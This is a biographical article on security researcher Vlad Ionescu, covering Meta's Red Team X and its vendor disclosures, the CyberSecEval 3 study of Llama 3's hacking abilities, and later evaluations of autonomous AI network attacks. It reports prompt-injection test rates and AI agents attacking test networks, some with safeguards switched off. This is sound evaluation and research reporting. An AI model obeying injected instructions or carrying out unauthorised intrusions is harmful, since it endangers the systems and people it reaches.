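# Vlad Ionescu: a career from Meta's red teams to RunSybil

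## Who Vlad Ionescu is, and what is known of the years before 2020

Vlad Ionescu is a security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of RunSybil. Ionescu works in offensive security, which means attacking systems with their owners' permission so that weaknesses can be fixed before criminals find them. RunSybil makes software that does this for its customers. The public part of Ionescu's career begins in 2020 with the founding of Red Team X at Facebook (now Meta), according to the notes to a podcast episode with Ionescu (Meta, 2023). Red Team X looks for flaws in other companies' products that Meta relies on. In July 2024, Ionescu and twelve co-authors published *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports Meta's tests of the security risks and hacking abilities of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, which can write,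 answer questions and produce code). RunSybil was founded in 2023, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*. The company's product, Sybil, uses AI agents, which are language models that have tools and take a series of actions towards a goal.

Penetration tests, bug bounties and red teams all come up in Ionescu's career. People outside the field tend to confuse them because they overlap, but they differ in who pays, what the attacker may target and what the attacker is likely to overlook.

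### Three ways to attack one web application

A hypothetical company of 300 people runs an invoicing service on the web. Customers log in, upload invoices as PDF files and approve payments. The company has four weaknesses it does not know about. Each invoice's web address ends in a number, such as 1042, and the server does not check whether the customer requesting an invoice owns it. An internal server uses an outdated browser to generate previews of uploaded files, and a malicious file can take over that browser. The help desk resets an employee's password for anyone who phones with that employee's name and staff number. Finally, the device staff use to connect from home, bought from an outside manufacturer, has a software flaw.

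For a penetration test, a company pays a security firm a fixed fee for, say, two weeks of work, regardless of how many flaws the tester finds. The contract allows attacks on the web application but not on the staff, phones or offices. The tester gets two customer accounts, notes the invoice numbers in one, and then requests those invoices from the other. The server returns them, so the tester has recorded the invoice flaw by the first afternoon. The tester might get to the preview server in the second week, if there is time. At the end, the company receives a report that describes each flaw, how to reproduce it and how to fix it.

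The contract also limits the test. A practitioner in Cobalt's *Pentester Spotlight* describes penetration tests as "time-boxed" and, mostly, best effort. Martin Žember, a tester since 2007, wrote more harshly in a talk abstract on the conference page DefCamp's *Martin Žember* that the customers themselves usually restrict what testers can do. In the imaginary company, nobody phones the help desk because the contract forbids it. Nobody looks at the code developers release in week three either, at least until the next contract. RunSybil bases its sales argument on that second gap, and Goldman reports its claim that software now changes continuously while security testing remains a scheduled event on a separate team's calendar. RunSybil has an obvious interest in saying so, but any test with an end date leaves this gap.

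A bug bounty hunter has no such contract. The company publishes rules and a scale of rewards, and anyone who follows the rules may look for bugs. ITPro's *Facebook offers bug hunter bounties* describes Facebook's early terms. Hunters had to report bugs privately, give Facebook reasonable time to respond before publishing anything, and make a good-faith effort to avoid privacy violations and damage. In return, Facebook promised not to sue them or call the police. A typical reward was $500, with more for certain bugs, and Facebook paid only once per bug.

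Those terms shape what hunters look for. The numbered addresses on the invoicing site are so easy to spot that several people might report them in the same week, and only one of them would be paid. A more patient hunter looks for flaws in the preview server, where the reward could be far larger. SC Media's *Security researcher discovers critical vulnerability in Facebook ad platform* describes a similar case at Meta in October 2024. Ben Sadeghipour found a way to run commands on an internal server behind Facebook's advertising platform, through an unpatched flaw in a copy of the Chrome browser running there without a screen. Meta fixed the problem within an hour of his report and paid $100,000.

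Sadeghipour did not test any further, which was sensible for an outsider on someone else's server. But stopping there limits what a bounty can reveal, because the company learns that an intruder could get in and much less about how far one could have gone. Hunters also have little reason to spend a month on an area that may contain no bugs, since they are paid only for valid ones. The help desk often goes untested too, because bounty programmes commonly forbid deceiving employees.

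A red team imitates a real attacker pursuing a specific goal against an organisation. Its members are usually salaried employees of that organisation, though a company can hire an outside firm for a single exercise. Here the goal might be to reach the payments database without the security staff noticing. The team may never open the invoicing site. One member might find an engineer's name online, phone the help desk, get a new password and log in as that engineer. The others might then spend three weeks moving quietly from machine to machine. Few people in the company know about the exercise, so it tests the defenders' alertness as well as the software. Žember's abstract describes a test this broad, with password guessing, phone calls, lock-picking and a visit to the building.

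Mandiant's *Attackers Don't Follow Rules* rates such exercises as far more effective than generic penetration testing when they are guided by intelligence about real attackers. Mandiant sells these exercises, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, and the comparison depends on what a company wants to learn. A red team needs only one way in, so the invoicing company could finish its exercise with a much better help desk while every customer's invoices remained open to every other customer. A red team exercise can also be narrow in scope. Mandiant describes a client, worried about attacks on chief executives, who asked for an exercise that covered only email access and only the primary organisation. Mandiant pointed out the limits of that brief.

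Large companies therefore use several methods at once. Facebook's *Designing Security for Billions* (2019) lists five layers of defence: programming frameworks that make certain mistakes harder, automated testing tools, reviews by other engineers, red team exercises and the bug bounty.

Probably none of the three kinds of attacker would break into the device for working from home. Two weeks is too short for a penetration tester to take a manufacturer's software apart. The invoicing company would pay bounty hunters nothing for bugs in the device if its terms resemble Facebook's early ones, which excluded third-party applications. The red team concentrates on its own organisation and already has the engineer's password. Red Team X worked on products like this one, made by other companies, and Meta describes it as a hybrid of a traditional red team and an elite bug-hunting group. RunSybil returned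 to penetration testing, using software that can keep working after the two weeks are over.

### Vulnerabilities, disclosure and CVE numbers

A bug is any mistake in a program, and most bugs do little harm, as Facebook noted in 2019. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system is meant to prevent. The missing ownership check on the invoicing site is a vulnerability because it lets one customer read another's documents, while a misspelt button there is only a bug.

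The company can repair its own site in an afternoon, since the only copy of the code runs on its own servers. The device for working from home is harder to fix, because only the manufacturer can write the repair and every owner then has to install it, including perhaps thousands of other companies. Whoever finds the flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. Publishing at once warns the owners, but it also shows attackers how to exploit a flaw that has no repair yet. Telling only the manufacturer keeps the method private, but the manufacturer can then take its time while owners keep using a device they wrongly trust. The common compromise is to report the flaw privately to the manufacturer, allow time for a repair, and publish afterwards. Finders and manufacturers often disagree about how long to wait, so some finders set a deadline in advance.

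Publication often comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier made of a year and a serial number. It lets the maker, the owners and the makers of scanning tools be sure that they mean the same flaw. A separate rating gives the flaw's severity.

SecurityWeek described a 2026 case in which Meta received reports of two WhatsApp flaws through its bug bounty programme, released fixes, and later published advisories with CVE numbers. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-23863, affected WhatsApp for Windows. An attacker could put NUL bytes (characters with the value zero, which many programs read as the end of text) into an attachment's name, so that the recipient saw a harmless file but opening it started a program. WhatsApp rated the flaw as medium in impact and named the version that fixed it, so users could check whether their own copy had the fix.

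Meta's *Bug bulletin* (2022) mentions both the bug hunting in Meta's own code and the work of Red Team X, which looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' hardware. According to Meta's podcast notes, the team works with the manufacturers so that everyone who uses the products gets the fix.

Advisories often credit the finder by name, and when someone works mostly inside a company, these credits are among the few records of their work that an outsider can check. GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, part of a public vulnerability database, includes two advisories that thank "Vlad Ionescu of Facebook Red Team X". That team did not exist before 2020, so neither advisory documents earlier work.

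### Education and employers before Facebook

No conference biography, company page or news profile of Ionescu seems to name a school, degree or employer before Facebook. The speaker page of a hacker conference, Summercon's *Vlad Ionescu*, consists of one sentence about RunSybil. Menlo Ventures, an investor in the company, gives Ionescu's title and nothing about their past. Goldman's article follows the other founder, Ari Herbert-Voss, from a youth in Utah to doctoral studies at Harvard and a job at OpenAI in 2019, but covers Ionescu only from their time at Meta. An earlier job is most likely to come up in the 2023 podcast, which has a 48-second segment labelled "Vlad Intro", but Meta's written notes to the episode don't mention one.

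It is unclear when Ionescu joined Facebook, but they were there by the spring of 2020. ETCentric's *Facebook’s Red Team X Finds Bugs in Third Party Products* (2021), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that Ionescu was working alongside Nat Hirsch, a manager of Facebook's red team, when the pandemic began.

It seems unlikely that Ionescu led Facebook's original red team in the years before 2020, although Goldman writes that he led "offensive security red teams" at Meta, and the plural could be read to include it. USENIX's speaker biography *Aaron Grattafiori* names Grattafiori as the head of that team around 2019, and Hirsch was managing it in 2020. ETCentric and Meta connect Ionescu's leadership with Red Team X.

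In its job advertisement *Security Research Engineer*, RunSybil describes its team as experts from OpenAI, Meta, Mandiant, Palantir, Cruise, Trail of Bits and Aptiv. The list covers the whole team, and Built In's *RunSybil* lists 13 employees. Other sources show that Herbert-Voss came from OpenAI and Ionescu from Meta. The other five names could come from any of the staff, and one person could account for several. Mandiant and Trail of Bits are security firms, so either would be a plausible employer for Ionescu before Facebook's red team, but the list is not evidence that Ionescu did or did not work at any of the five.

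Profile sites add a further risk, because several people share the name. Stackforce's *Vlad A. Ionescu* is about a software founder who worked at Google, and another profile, *Vlad Ionescu*, is about a marketing investor. University College Cork's *Vlad Radu Ionescu* is about a doctoral student, the easiest of the three to mistake for the Ionescu of Red Team X and RunSybil because both work in security. None of the three is the same person, so their degrees and jobs are not evidence of what he did before 2020.

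## Founding and leading Red Team X at Facebook, 2020 to 2023

Ionescu and Nat Hirsch, the manager of Facebook's red team, started Red Team X in the spring of 2020, soon after the pandemic sent office workers home. Most public information about the team's first year comes from a March 2021 WIRED article. ETCentric summarised it, and Tech Newsday's *Facebook’s Red Team X Looks For Bugs Outside The Walls* (2021) is a shorter version that names The Next Web as its source. The two accounts match so closely that both are probably based on WIRED's article, so their agreement that Ionescu headed the team should count as one report. Meta's 2023 podcast notes are a separate source for the founding year and Ionescu's role in starting the team.

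### Why remote work led to a second red team

Tech Newsday quotes Ionescu describing Covid as "an opportunity to take a step back" and to think about what might be next for the red team. According to Meta's podcast notes, the sudden move to home working also challenged earlier assumptions about security. The notes don't list those assumptions, but one was probably that staff reach internal systems from inside the office. Employees at home connect through a VPN (virtual private network), which carries traffic to the company's network over an encrypted link. Companies often buy their VPN software from an outside manufacturer, so in 2020 a flaw in a single product could affect most of a workforce.

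As the pandemic went on, Facebook's own engineers increasingly asked the red team to examine products outside its traditional scope, according to the WIRED passage that ETCentric quotes. An ordinary red team needs only one way into its own organisation, so it is badly placed to take on such requests. Cedric Owens, who led a corporate red team, said most internal teams lack the time, resources or skills to hunt regularly for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. He thought a sister team like Red Team X would help when a red team wanted to imitate a more advanced attacker who already has a zero-day.

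Red Team X worked independently of the original red team. A red team exercise ends with advice to colleagues, who can act on it themselves, whereas Red Team X had to persuade another company to change its product.

Google's Project Zero, a group of researchers set up in 2014, also looks for unknown flaws in other companies' products and reports them. It concentrates on widely used software, such as browsers and phone operating systems, with the aim of making attacks on internet users in general more expensive. Red Team X chose its targets from what Facebook itself relied on, and examined products ranging from the iPhone to a power controller that few people outside the trade have heard of.

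### Choosing what to attack

Ionescu described the team's scope as "pretty much anything that would be consequential to Facebook as a company". In 2021 the team had six hackers to cover this, working on hardware and software. They designed an intake process that required Facebook employees to ask specific questions about the product they wanted examined. Without such questions, Ionescu said, the team would spend "six months poking around", which would not be very useful.

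If an engineer asks whether a VPN program is secure, a researcher could study it for six months and still be unable to answer, because failing to find a flaw does not prove that there are none. If the engineer instead asks whether someone with an ordinary account on a laptop could use the program to read files that the account should not be able to open, the researcher knows which parts of the program to look at first and roughly when to stop. This matters for a team of six, because two people studying one program for six months would use a sixth of the team's time for the year.

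The drawback is that the person asking has to guess where the danger lies, and a serious flaw may be somewhere nobody thought to ask about. It still seems like a sensible trade-off for a team of six with everything Facebook bought to examine.

The team seems to have kept working on request after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In an undated job advertisement, *Offensive Security Engineer, Red Team X*, Meta sought someone to build relationships with "internal customers" and refine the service targets it used to measure the team's work. It wanted at least ten years' experience in security research and offensive security, including searching for vulnerabilities in operating systems and hardware.

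Ionescu also said the team's mission "speaks directly to trying to secure the supply chain for Facebook", meaning the outside products and companies it depends on. Supply chains had become a much more prominent worry by the time WIRED's article appeared, after investigators revealed in December 2020 that suspected Russian state-backed hackers had penetrated SolarWinds, a maker of IT management software. ETCentric repeats WIRED's remark that the team's emergence looked well timed. However, the SolarWinds attackers slipped their own code into the company's software updates, whereas Red Team X mostly looked for manufacturers' accidental mistakes. A team examining a finished product might notice a planted back door, but a search for ordinary programming errors could easily miss one.

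### Deadlines for manufacturers

In September 2020, a few months after the team began, Facebook published rules for reporting flaws in other companies' products. According to *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 11 September 2020* (2020), a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, a company had 21 days to acknowledge a report and 90 days to fix the flaw, and Facebook might publish details of the flaw if the company missed either deadline. One of the newsletter's editors commented that 90 days was becoming the standard, though complex bugs could make that deadline hard to meet.

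Meta's *Facebook's Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* starts both periods on the day Facebook sends the report. If Facebook wrote to a manufacturer on 1 September, it would expect a reply by 22 September and a fix, or at least evidence of reasonable progress, by 30 November. Facebook would generally refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement about an individual flaw, so a manufacturer could not use one to keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

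Facebook could shorten or extend the deadlines. It might publish early if attackers were already using the flaw and a warning would help people protect themselves, or if a manufacturer had a working fix and was needlessly delaying its release. It might wait longer than 90 days for a product with a slow release cycle. This leaves Facebook a lot of discretion, but a rigid rule would probably work badly for owners of industrial equipment, who may be unable to install an update for months.

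It is unclear whether Ionescu helped to write the policy. They discussed disclosure policy for about ten of the 41 minutes of the 2023 podcast, longer than any other subject.

### The disclosures of early 2021

The first flaw Red Team X made public, on 13 January 2021, was in Cisco's VPN program AnyConnect. That day, Cisco published an advisory about a flaw in AnyConnect's upgrade component and thanked a Facebook employee for reporting it. This is almost certainly the same flaw, because the date, product and employer all match. It let someone with an ordinary account on a computer read any file on the machine by sending the upgrade component a specially written command.

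To use the flaw, an attacker first needed a valid login on the machine itself, and the flaw did not let them alter files. Cisco's published ratings work out at 5.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and Tenable's *CVE-2021-1258* lists the flaw as medium. Cisco fixed the Windows, macOS and Linux versions and confirmed that the flaw did not affect the versions for iPhone, iPad and Android. There was no workaround, so users had to install the update. By 23 February Cisco knew that working attack code was available, though it was not aware of anyone using it maliciously.

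Two further disclosures came out around the time of WIRED's article. One concerned Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and a module for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. The flaw would have been difficult but not impossible to exploit, and Amazon fixed it. Its seriousness is hard to judge without knowing more about what an attacker would have gained.

The other concerned Eltek's Smartpack R, a controller that monitors and manages the flow of electrical power. ETCentric reports that "both bugs" came from missing web protections, which in context most likely means two bugs in the controller rather than one in each company's product. A hacker on the same network could have run malicious JavaScript code and perhaps manipulated or sabotaged the controller. Eltek fixed the problem.

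WIRED explained that a social media company might worry about a power controller because such networked devices are increasingly common in offices and even in residential buildings. The Eltek case illustrates Ionescu's broad scope better than the Cisco one, since almost any company's security team would think to worry about its VPN.

### The findings Meta published in 2022

Meta's July 2022 bulletin described four more sets of findings, covering 19 CVE numbers. Seven were for flaws in two Schneider Electric modules that connect the company's M580 industrial controllers, small computers that run machinery, to a network. An attacker could combine the flaws to get past several checks on a module's firmware (its built-in software) and replace it remotely, either permanently disabling the module or leaving a hidden way back in. The attacker first needed access to the network and a valid password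 for the privileged "installer" account. When Meta published the bulletin, Schneider Electric was still working on fixes and checking which of its other products had the same problems.

Another seven numbers covered flaws in Airspan base stations, which connect phones to a 4G network. An attacker could take full control of a base station and cut off cell service. The attacker would also have received users' traffic in encrypted form, but Meta found that they could not have decrypted it. The greater danger was probably that the attacker could have used the base station to move further into the phone company's network, or even to reach other major operators. Red Team X checked Airspan's fixes itself.

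The Apple finding was a single flaw with a 2021 CVE number. It allowed an attacker to run code in the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else on the device. Someone on the team found it by reading Apple's kernel code and experimenting. Meta introduces it as a flaw in Big Sur, a version of macOS, but Apple's fixes also covered iPhones, iPads and Apple TVs, so it probably affected far more people than any of the team's other published findings.

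EternalTerminal, the last of the four, is an open-source program for controlling another computer remotely that reconnects automatically after the network drops. The team read its code and found several bugs. The worst let an attacker change the owner of any file on the machine and then use that to gain complete control. Projects like this may have no security staff, but the maintainers patched all four numbered flaws.

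### What Ionescu found personally

The available sources don't credit Ionescu by name for any of the disclosures above. Cisco thanked Michael Henry of Facebook for the AnyConnect report. Meta's bulletin credits the 2022 findings to Red Team X without naming any members, and the summaries of WIRED's article do the same for the Amazon and Eltek flaws.

The two advisories in GCVE's database that thank Ionescu are therefore the best evidence of their own technical work at Facebook. The database's list of credits gives the wording of the thanks but not the product or manufacturer, so it is unclear what Ionescu reported. Both credits use the plural "vulnerabilities", which makes the single flaws in the Cisco, Amazon and Apple products unlikely matches. Eltek, Schneider Electric, Airspan and EternalTerminal remain possible, as does a product that neither WIRED nor Meta's bulletin covered.

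The two credits that name Ionescu are nearly identical, except that one ends with "described in this document". The same organisation probably wrote both, and they may concern the same flaws, so they may not represent two separate discoveries. Both thank Ionescu "for reports", which does not mean that Ionescu made the discoveries unaided, because the head of a team may well submit a report on colleagues' work. A third entry credits only "Facebook Red Team X".

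Ionescu could still have contributed a lot, because the team's head would have had a large say in which requests it accepted and how long it spent on each. For six people covering a whole company, those choices probably mattered as much as skill at finding bugs, but outsiders can't check them the way they can check a credit.

### The 2023 podcast

The last dated record of Ionescu speaking for Red Team X is an episode of Meta's engineering podcast from 29 June 2023. Meta identifies the guest as "Vlad I.", the team's founder. Ionescu discussed how the team chose the targets with the highest impact. The episode also covered the difference between hardware and software work, notable disclosures, and how to get into offensive security.

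Ionescu gets slightly more credit in the notes than in the 2021 accounts, which also credit Hirsch with seeing the opportunity. Both versions could be true if Hirsch, as manager of the existing team, backed a plan that Ionescu then carried out. The notes do not state whether Ionescu still headed the team in June 2023, though it would be odd for Meta to choose Ionescu as its guest if they had already handed the team over.

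### How senior Ionescu was at Meta

Coverage of RunSybil's funding in 2026 describes this period in three ways, with varying accuracy. Goldman's phrase, "offensive security red teams", matches the 2021 reporting except for the plural, which could be right if Ionescu took on a second team later.

A news digest on Simplify, a job board, describes Ionescu as the "former head of offensive security red team at Meta". Readers would naturally take that to mean the company's main red team, which Hirsch managed when Red Team X began. The digest repeats much of Goldman's article, including the list of angel investors, so it is probably a loose paraphrase and adds no independent evidence.

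The least accurate version is that Ionescu "built the red team at Meta". It comes from TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), a summary of an interview with Ari Herbert-Voss, RunSybil's other founder. USENIX's biography shows that Facebook's original red team was already running under Aaron Grattafiori around 2019, and Ionescu built a second team beside it. The mistake could come from Herbert-Voss or from whoever condensed the interview, and dropping the "X" from "Red Team X" would be enough to cause it.

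Besides these two red teams, Meta had a separate Privacy Red Team, whose mission Renardy (2023) presented in *Utilizing Your Red Team For Privacy*. By 2023, "the red team at Meta" could therefore refer to at least three groups. The job advertisement for Red Team X places it alongside other teams in an Offensive Security Group, and there is no sign that Ionescu ran that group. The 2021 reporting supports the narrower claim that he launched Red Team X with Hirsch and headed it.

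## Co-author of Meta's 2024 study of AI hacking abilities

CyberSecEval 3, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, is the only AI security study Ionescu co-authored during his years at Meta. Wan and colleagues tested how much Llama 3, then Meta's newest family of language models, could help a hacker, and how easily a hacker could turn the models against the people using them. Most of the results concern the largest model, Llama 3 405B.

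### Ionescu's part in the work

Ionescu is the eleventh of 13 authors. Shengye Wan is listed first and Joshua Saxe last, and the names between them are in alphabetical order by first name, from Cyrus to Yue. Ionescu's position therefore probably doesn't indicate how much he contributed, though in many scientific fields it would suggest a minor contribution.

The title page does not list the authors' employers or jobs. The contact address is Saxe's at Meta, and the acknowledgements include a long list of teams, among them the Offensive Security Group, which also appears in the job advertisement for Red Team X. The paper does not list who designed, ran or wrote up each test, so Ionescu's share of the work is unknown. He may well have worked on the hacking experiments, since he had led a red team, but the paper contains no evidence that he did.

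Ionescu became an author only with the third version. The first, *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), neither lists Ionescu as an author nor thanks them. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), released that April, thanks Ionescu and two others for technical support and feedback, so Ionescu was helping with the project at least three months before the third paper came out.

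*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists a Vlad Ionescu among the people at Meta who built Llama 3. This is almost certainly the same person, since eight of the other CyberSecEval 3 authors are listed too. Seven of those eight are "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project. Ionescu is in the larger group of contributors, who worked on it for at least a fifth of the project. This is the best available hint of how much time Ionescu gave to Meta's AI work, though it covers Llama 3 as a whole and does not describe anyone's role.

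### Eight risks, three of them new

Wan and colleagues divided the risks into two groups. The first covers attacks on third parties by someone using a model. The second covers harm to developers who build a model into an application, or to the application's users. The three tests new in version 3 all measure offensive ability.

| Risk | First tested in | Result for Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| **To third parties** | | |
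| Deceiving people with personalised messages | Version 3 | Human graders gave it 2.62 out of 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 |
| Helping a human hacker | Version 3 | No statistically significant benefit |
| Attacking a computer alone | Version 3 | Succeeded mostly at early steps |
| Exploiting flaws in very small programs | Version 2 | Better than GPT-4 Turbo, but no breakthrough |
| **To developers and users** | | |
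| Obeying instructions that an attacker slips into its input | Version 2 | Failed 22% of tests |
| Suggesting insecure code | Version 1 | 31% when completing code, 39% when writing it from a description |
| Running malicious code for a user | Version 2 | Complied 1% of the time |
| Agreeing to help with cyberattacks | Version 1 | Refused about as often as comparable models |

The deception scores are only a rough guide, because another language model played the victim. They measure how persuasive the messages seemed to graders, whose judgments may not predict what would fool a real employee.

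The tests of a human hacker's assistant and of a model working alone come closest to what red teams and penetration testers do.

### Hacking with and without the model

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help than without it. To measure it, Wan and colleagues asked Meta employees to volunteer, and 62 of the 141 who did completed the study. Half of the 62 were experts, with experience such as professional red teaming or penetration testing. The other 31 counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could already use a Linux terminal, so they were well ahead of a typical beginner.

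Each volunteer attacked two practice machines of similar difficulty on Hack The Box, a service that hosts hacking exercises. They had an hour on the first machine with only a search engine, and an hour on the second, when they could also consult Llama 3 405B through a chat window, with no moderation of its answers. They tried to take complete control of each machine in four phases: finding out which services it was running, identifying a possible weakness, getting in, and gaining full administrator rights. Volunteers timed themselves, and the study's leader corrected their times against transcripts of what they had typed.

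Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%. Both totals are low, at about one phase per novice without the model and 1.3 with it, and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour. When novices completed the same phase in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes on each.

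Neither group's change was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.75 for experts and 0.34 for novices. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time.

The model may still have helped. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only a large effect, because it had few participants and their skill varied widely. It could easily have missed a real improvement of 22% among novices.

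Everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, which adds to the uncertainty. They may have done better in the second hour because they had warmed up, or worse because the session was running into their next meeting. One volunteer lost time by letting the model finish its long answers so that the observers would have the full text. Starting half the volunteers with the model would have fixed much of the ordering problem, but not the small number of volunteers. Any difference in difficulty between the two machines should roughly cancel out, because half of each group started with one machine and half with the other.

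Both machines also came from Hack The Box's easiest levels, so the results may not hold for harder targets.

The volunteers' impressions were more favourable than their results. With the model, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts thought they had learned faster or more efficiently, but those who felt most helped were barely more likely to have sped up. One expert was pleased to find that the model was as bad at the exercises as they were.

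### The model attacking alone

In the autonomous test, the model worked without a human hacker. It wrote a command, a program ran it on an attacking computer, and the output became the model's next prompt, for 100 rounds. The target was a Windows server with deliberate weaknesses, on an isolated network. The researchers based the goals on the behaviour of ransomware gangs, which break into a network, lock up the victim's files and demand payment.

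Four models made the 85 runs, although the main text reads as if one model made them all. The appendix shows that Llama 3 405B made 23, a smaller Llama model 20, GPT-4 Turbo 22, and Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, 20.

The models handled the beginning of an attack well, finding the server and working out which services it was running. They sometimes identified a weakness too, but struggled to choose and apply the right technique. Wan and colleagues described the attempts at exploitation as entirely unsuccessful and saw no ability to keep access to the server or do damage there. The models failed even though their instructions included a short list of leaked passwords, one of which was genuine.

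The run-by-run results in the appendix are slightly better. Every model completed at least one challenge the researchers rated medium risk, and Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo completed several, including moving data across the network. No model completed a high-risk challenge. Some of these successes may be wrong, because language models graded the runs and the researchers found that a grading model had produced false positives.

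The researchers used a single agent with fairly plain instructions and did not try prompting methods that make a model plan or check its own work. They knew this could greatly affect the results. A month earlier, Google researchers had reported results up to 20 times better on CyberSecEval 2 after building suitable tools around the models. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what Llama 3 could do with little help, but a poor idea of what a skilled attacker could have built with it.

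Wan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents based on Llama 3. That conclusion seems somewhat stronger than the evidence allowed, especially as Meta was publishing the model for anyone to download and adapt. They recommended that cloud companies add Llama Guard 3, a filter that detects requests for help with attacks, but someone running their own copy of the model could leave the filter out. Others were already more optimistic about autonomous hacking, and the paper mentions two startups with products for it, XBOW and RunSybil.

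### From 2024 to 2026

These results describe the models of mid-2024 and quickly went out of date. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to check them. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

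Much of the improvement was very recent. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. In Meta's study, no novice had taken full control of an easy practice machine. The comparison is loose because Meta's novices had an hour and did the hacking themselves, while the engineers left all of it to the model. But the model's ability to do the whole job is a large part of what changed.

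Mythos Preview had the source code to read, whereas Meta's autonomous test required models to attack a running machine from outside. The British government's AI Security Institute has run tests closer to Meta's. In one, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model attacked a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person, and the model completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. The institute also noted that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. That fits Meta's findings and makes it less likely that Llama 3 failed only because of a poor test.

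Bigger computing budgets explain some of the progress. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. Meta's limit of 100 rounds may therefore have held its models back a little.

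The models themselves also improved a lot. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models on the same fairly small budget. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about eightfold every 14 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend.

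By December 2026 the AI Security Institute had a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public might not get the same results.

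Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, whereas models in 2024 could not reliably get into one weakened server. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

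## Co-founding RunSybil and serving as its technology chief, 2023 to 2026

Ionescu's move from Meta to RunSybil is hard to date. Goldman writes that Ionescu and Ari Herbert-Voss co-founded the company in 2023, and Menlo Ventures gives the same year. Yet Ionescu was a guest on Meta's podcast at the end of June 2023 and a co-author of CyberSecEval 3 in July 2024. In that paper, Wan and colleagues cite RunSybil as a startup that had recently announced an autonomous hacking product, without mentioning there that a co-author had any connection with it.

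### When Ionescu left Meta

Ionescu may have left Meta in late 2023 or early 2024 and received credit on the paper for earlier work, as people who change jobs often do. The acknowledgement in CyberSecEval 2 suggests Ionescu was still helping in spring 2024, although researchers sometimes thank outsiders.

Alternatively, Herbert-Voss may have started RunSybil without Ionescu, who joined later and took the title of co-founder. This fits well with Goldman's account, which describes Herbert-Voss deciding to leave OpenAI and start RunSybil as a research project but does not mention Ionescu at that point. Startups often give the co-founder title to someone who arrives before there is much of a company, so RunSybil could have begun in 2023 and Ionescu could have joined after that year.

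Ionescu could also have worked on both at once, but that seems less likely because large employers usually restrict outside businesses so close to an employee's job. Meta might, however, have tolerated a research project with no customers.

Goldman, Menlo Ventures and Summercon all describe Ionescu as a co-founder, but none gives a date for the departure. Ionescu almost certainly left between the June 2023 podcast and Summercon's 2025 conference, which introduced Ionescu as RunSybil's co-founder and chief technology officer. Given the Meta paper, 2024 seems the most likely year, and Ionescu probably joined a project that Herbert-Voss had already begun.

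### What the two founders brought

Herbert-Voss was OpenAI's first security research hire. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, he sent a couple of hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, then head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked him to do security research at OpenAI. He told Goldman that GPT-2 "changes everything about the economics" of running a hacking campaign.

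Herbert-Voss stayed at OpenAI for about three years, according to TBPN Digest, and worked on GPT-3 and on Codex, a model that writes code. He also built OpenAI's first system for checking whether customers were following its terms of service. While reviewing anonymised model outputs, he found a request to lock a file system and couldn't tell whether it came from a student or someone writing ransomware. He concluded that blocking bad users one at a time would never keep up. TBPN Digest's summary is wrong about Ionescu's job at Meta, so its details need some caution, but the three years are consistent with Goldman's account that Herbert-Voss left because of worries that grew in 2022.

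Herbert-Voss therefore knew how companies build large models and how people might abuse them. Ionescu had run a team that broke into unfamiliar products, then helped Meta measure how well language models could do the same work. The founders told Goldman that few people understand both sides.

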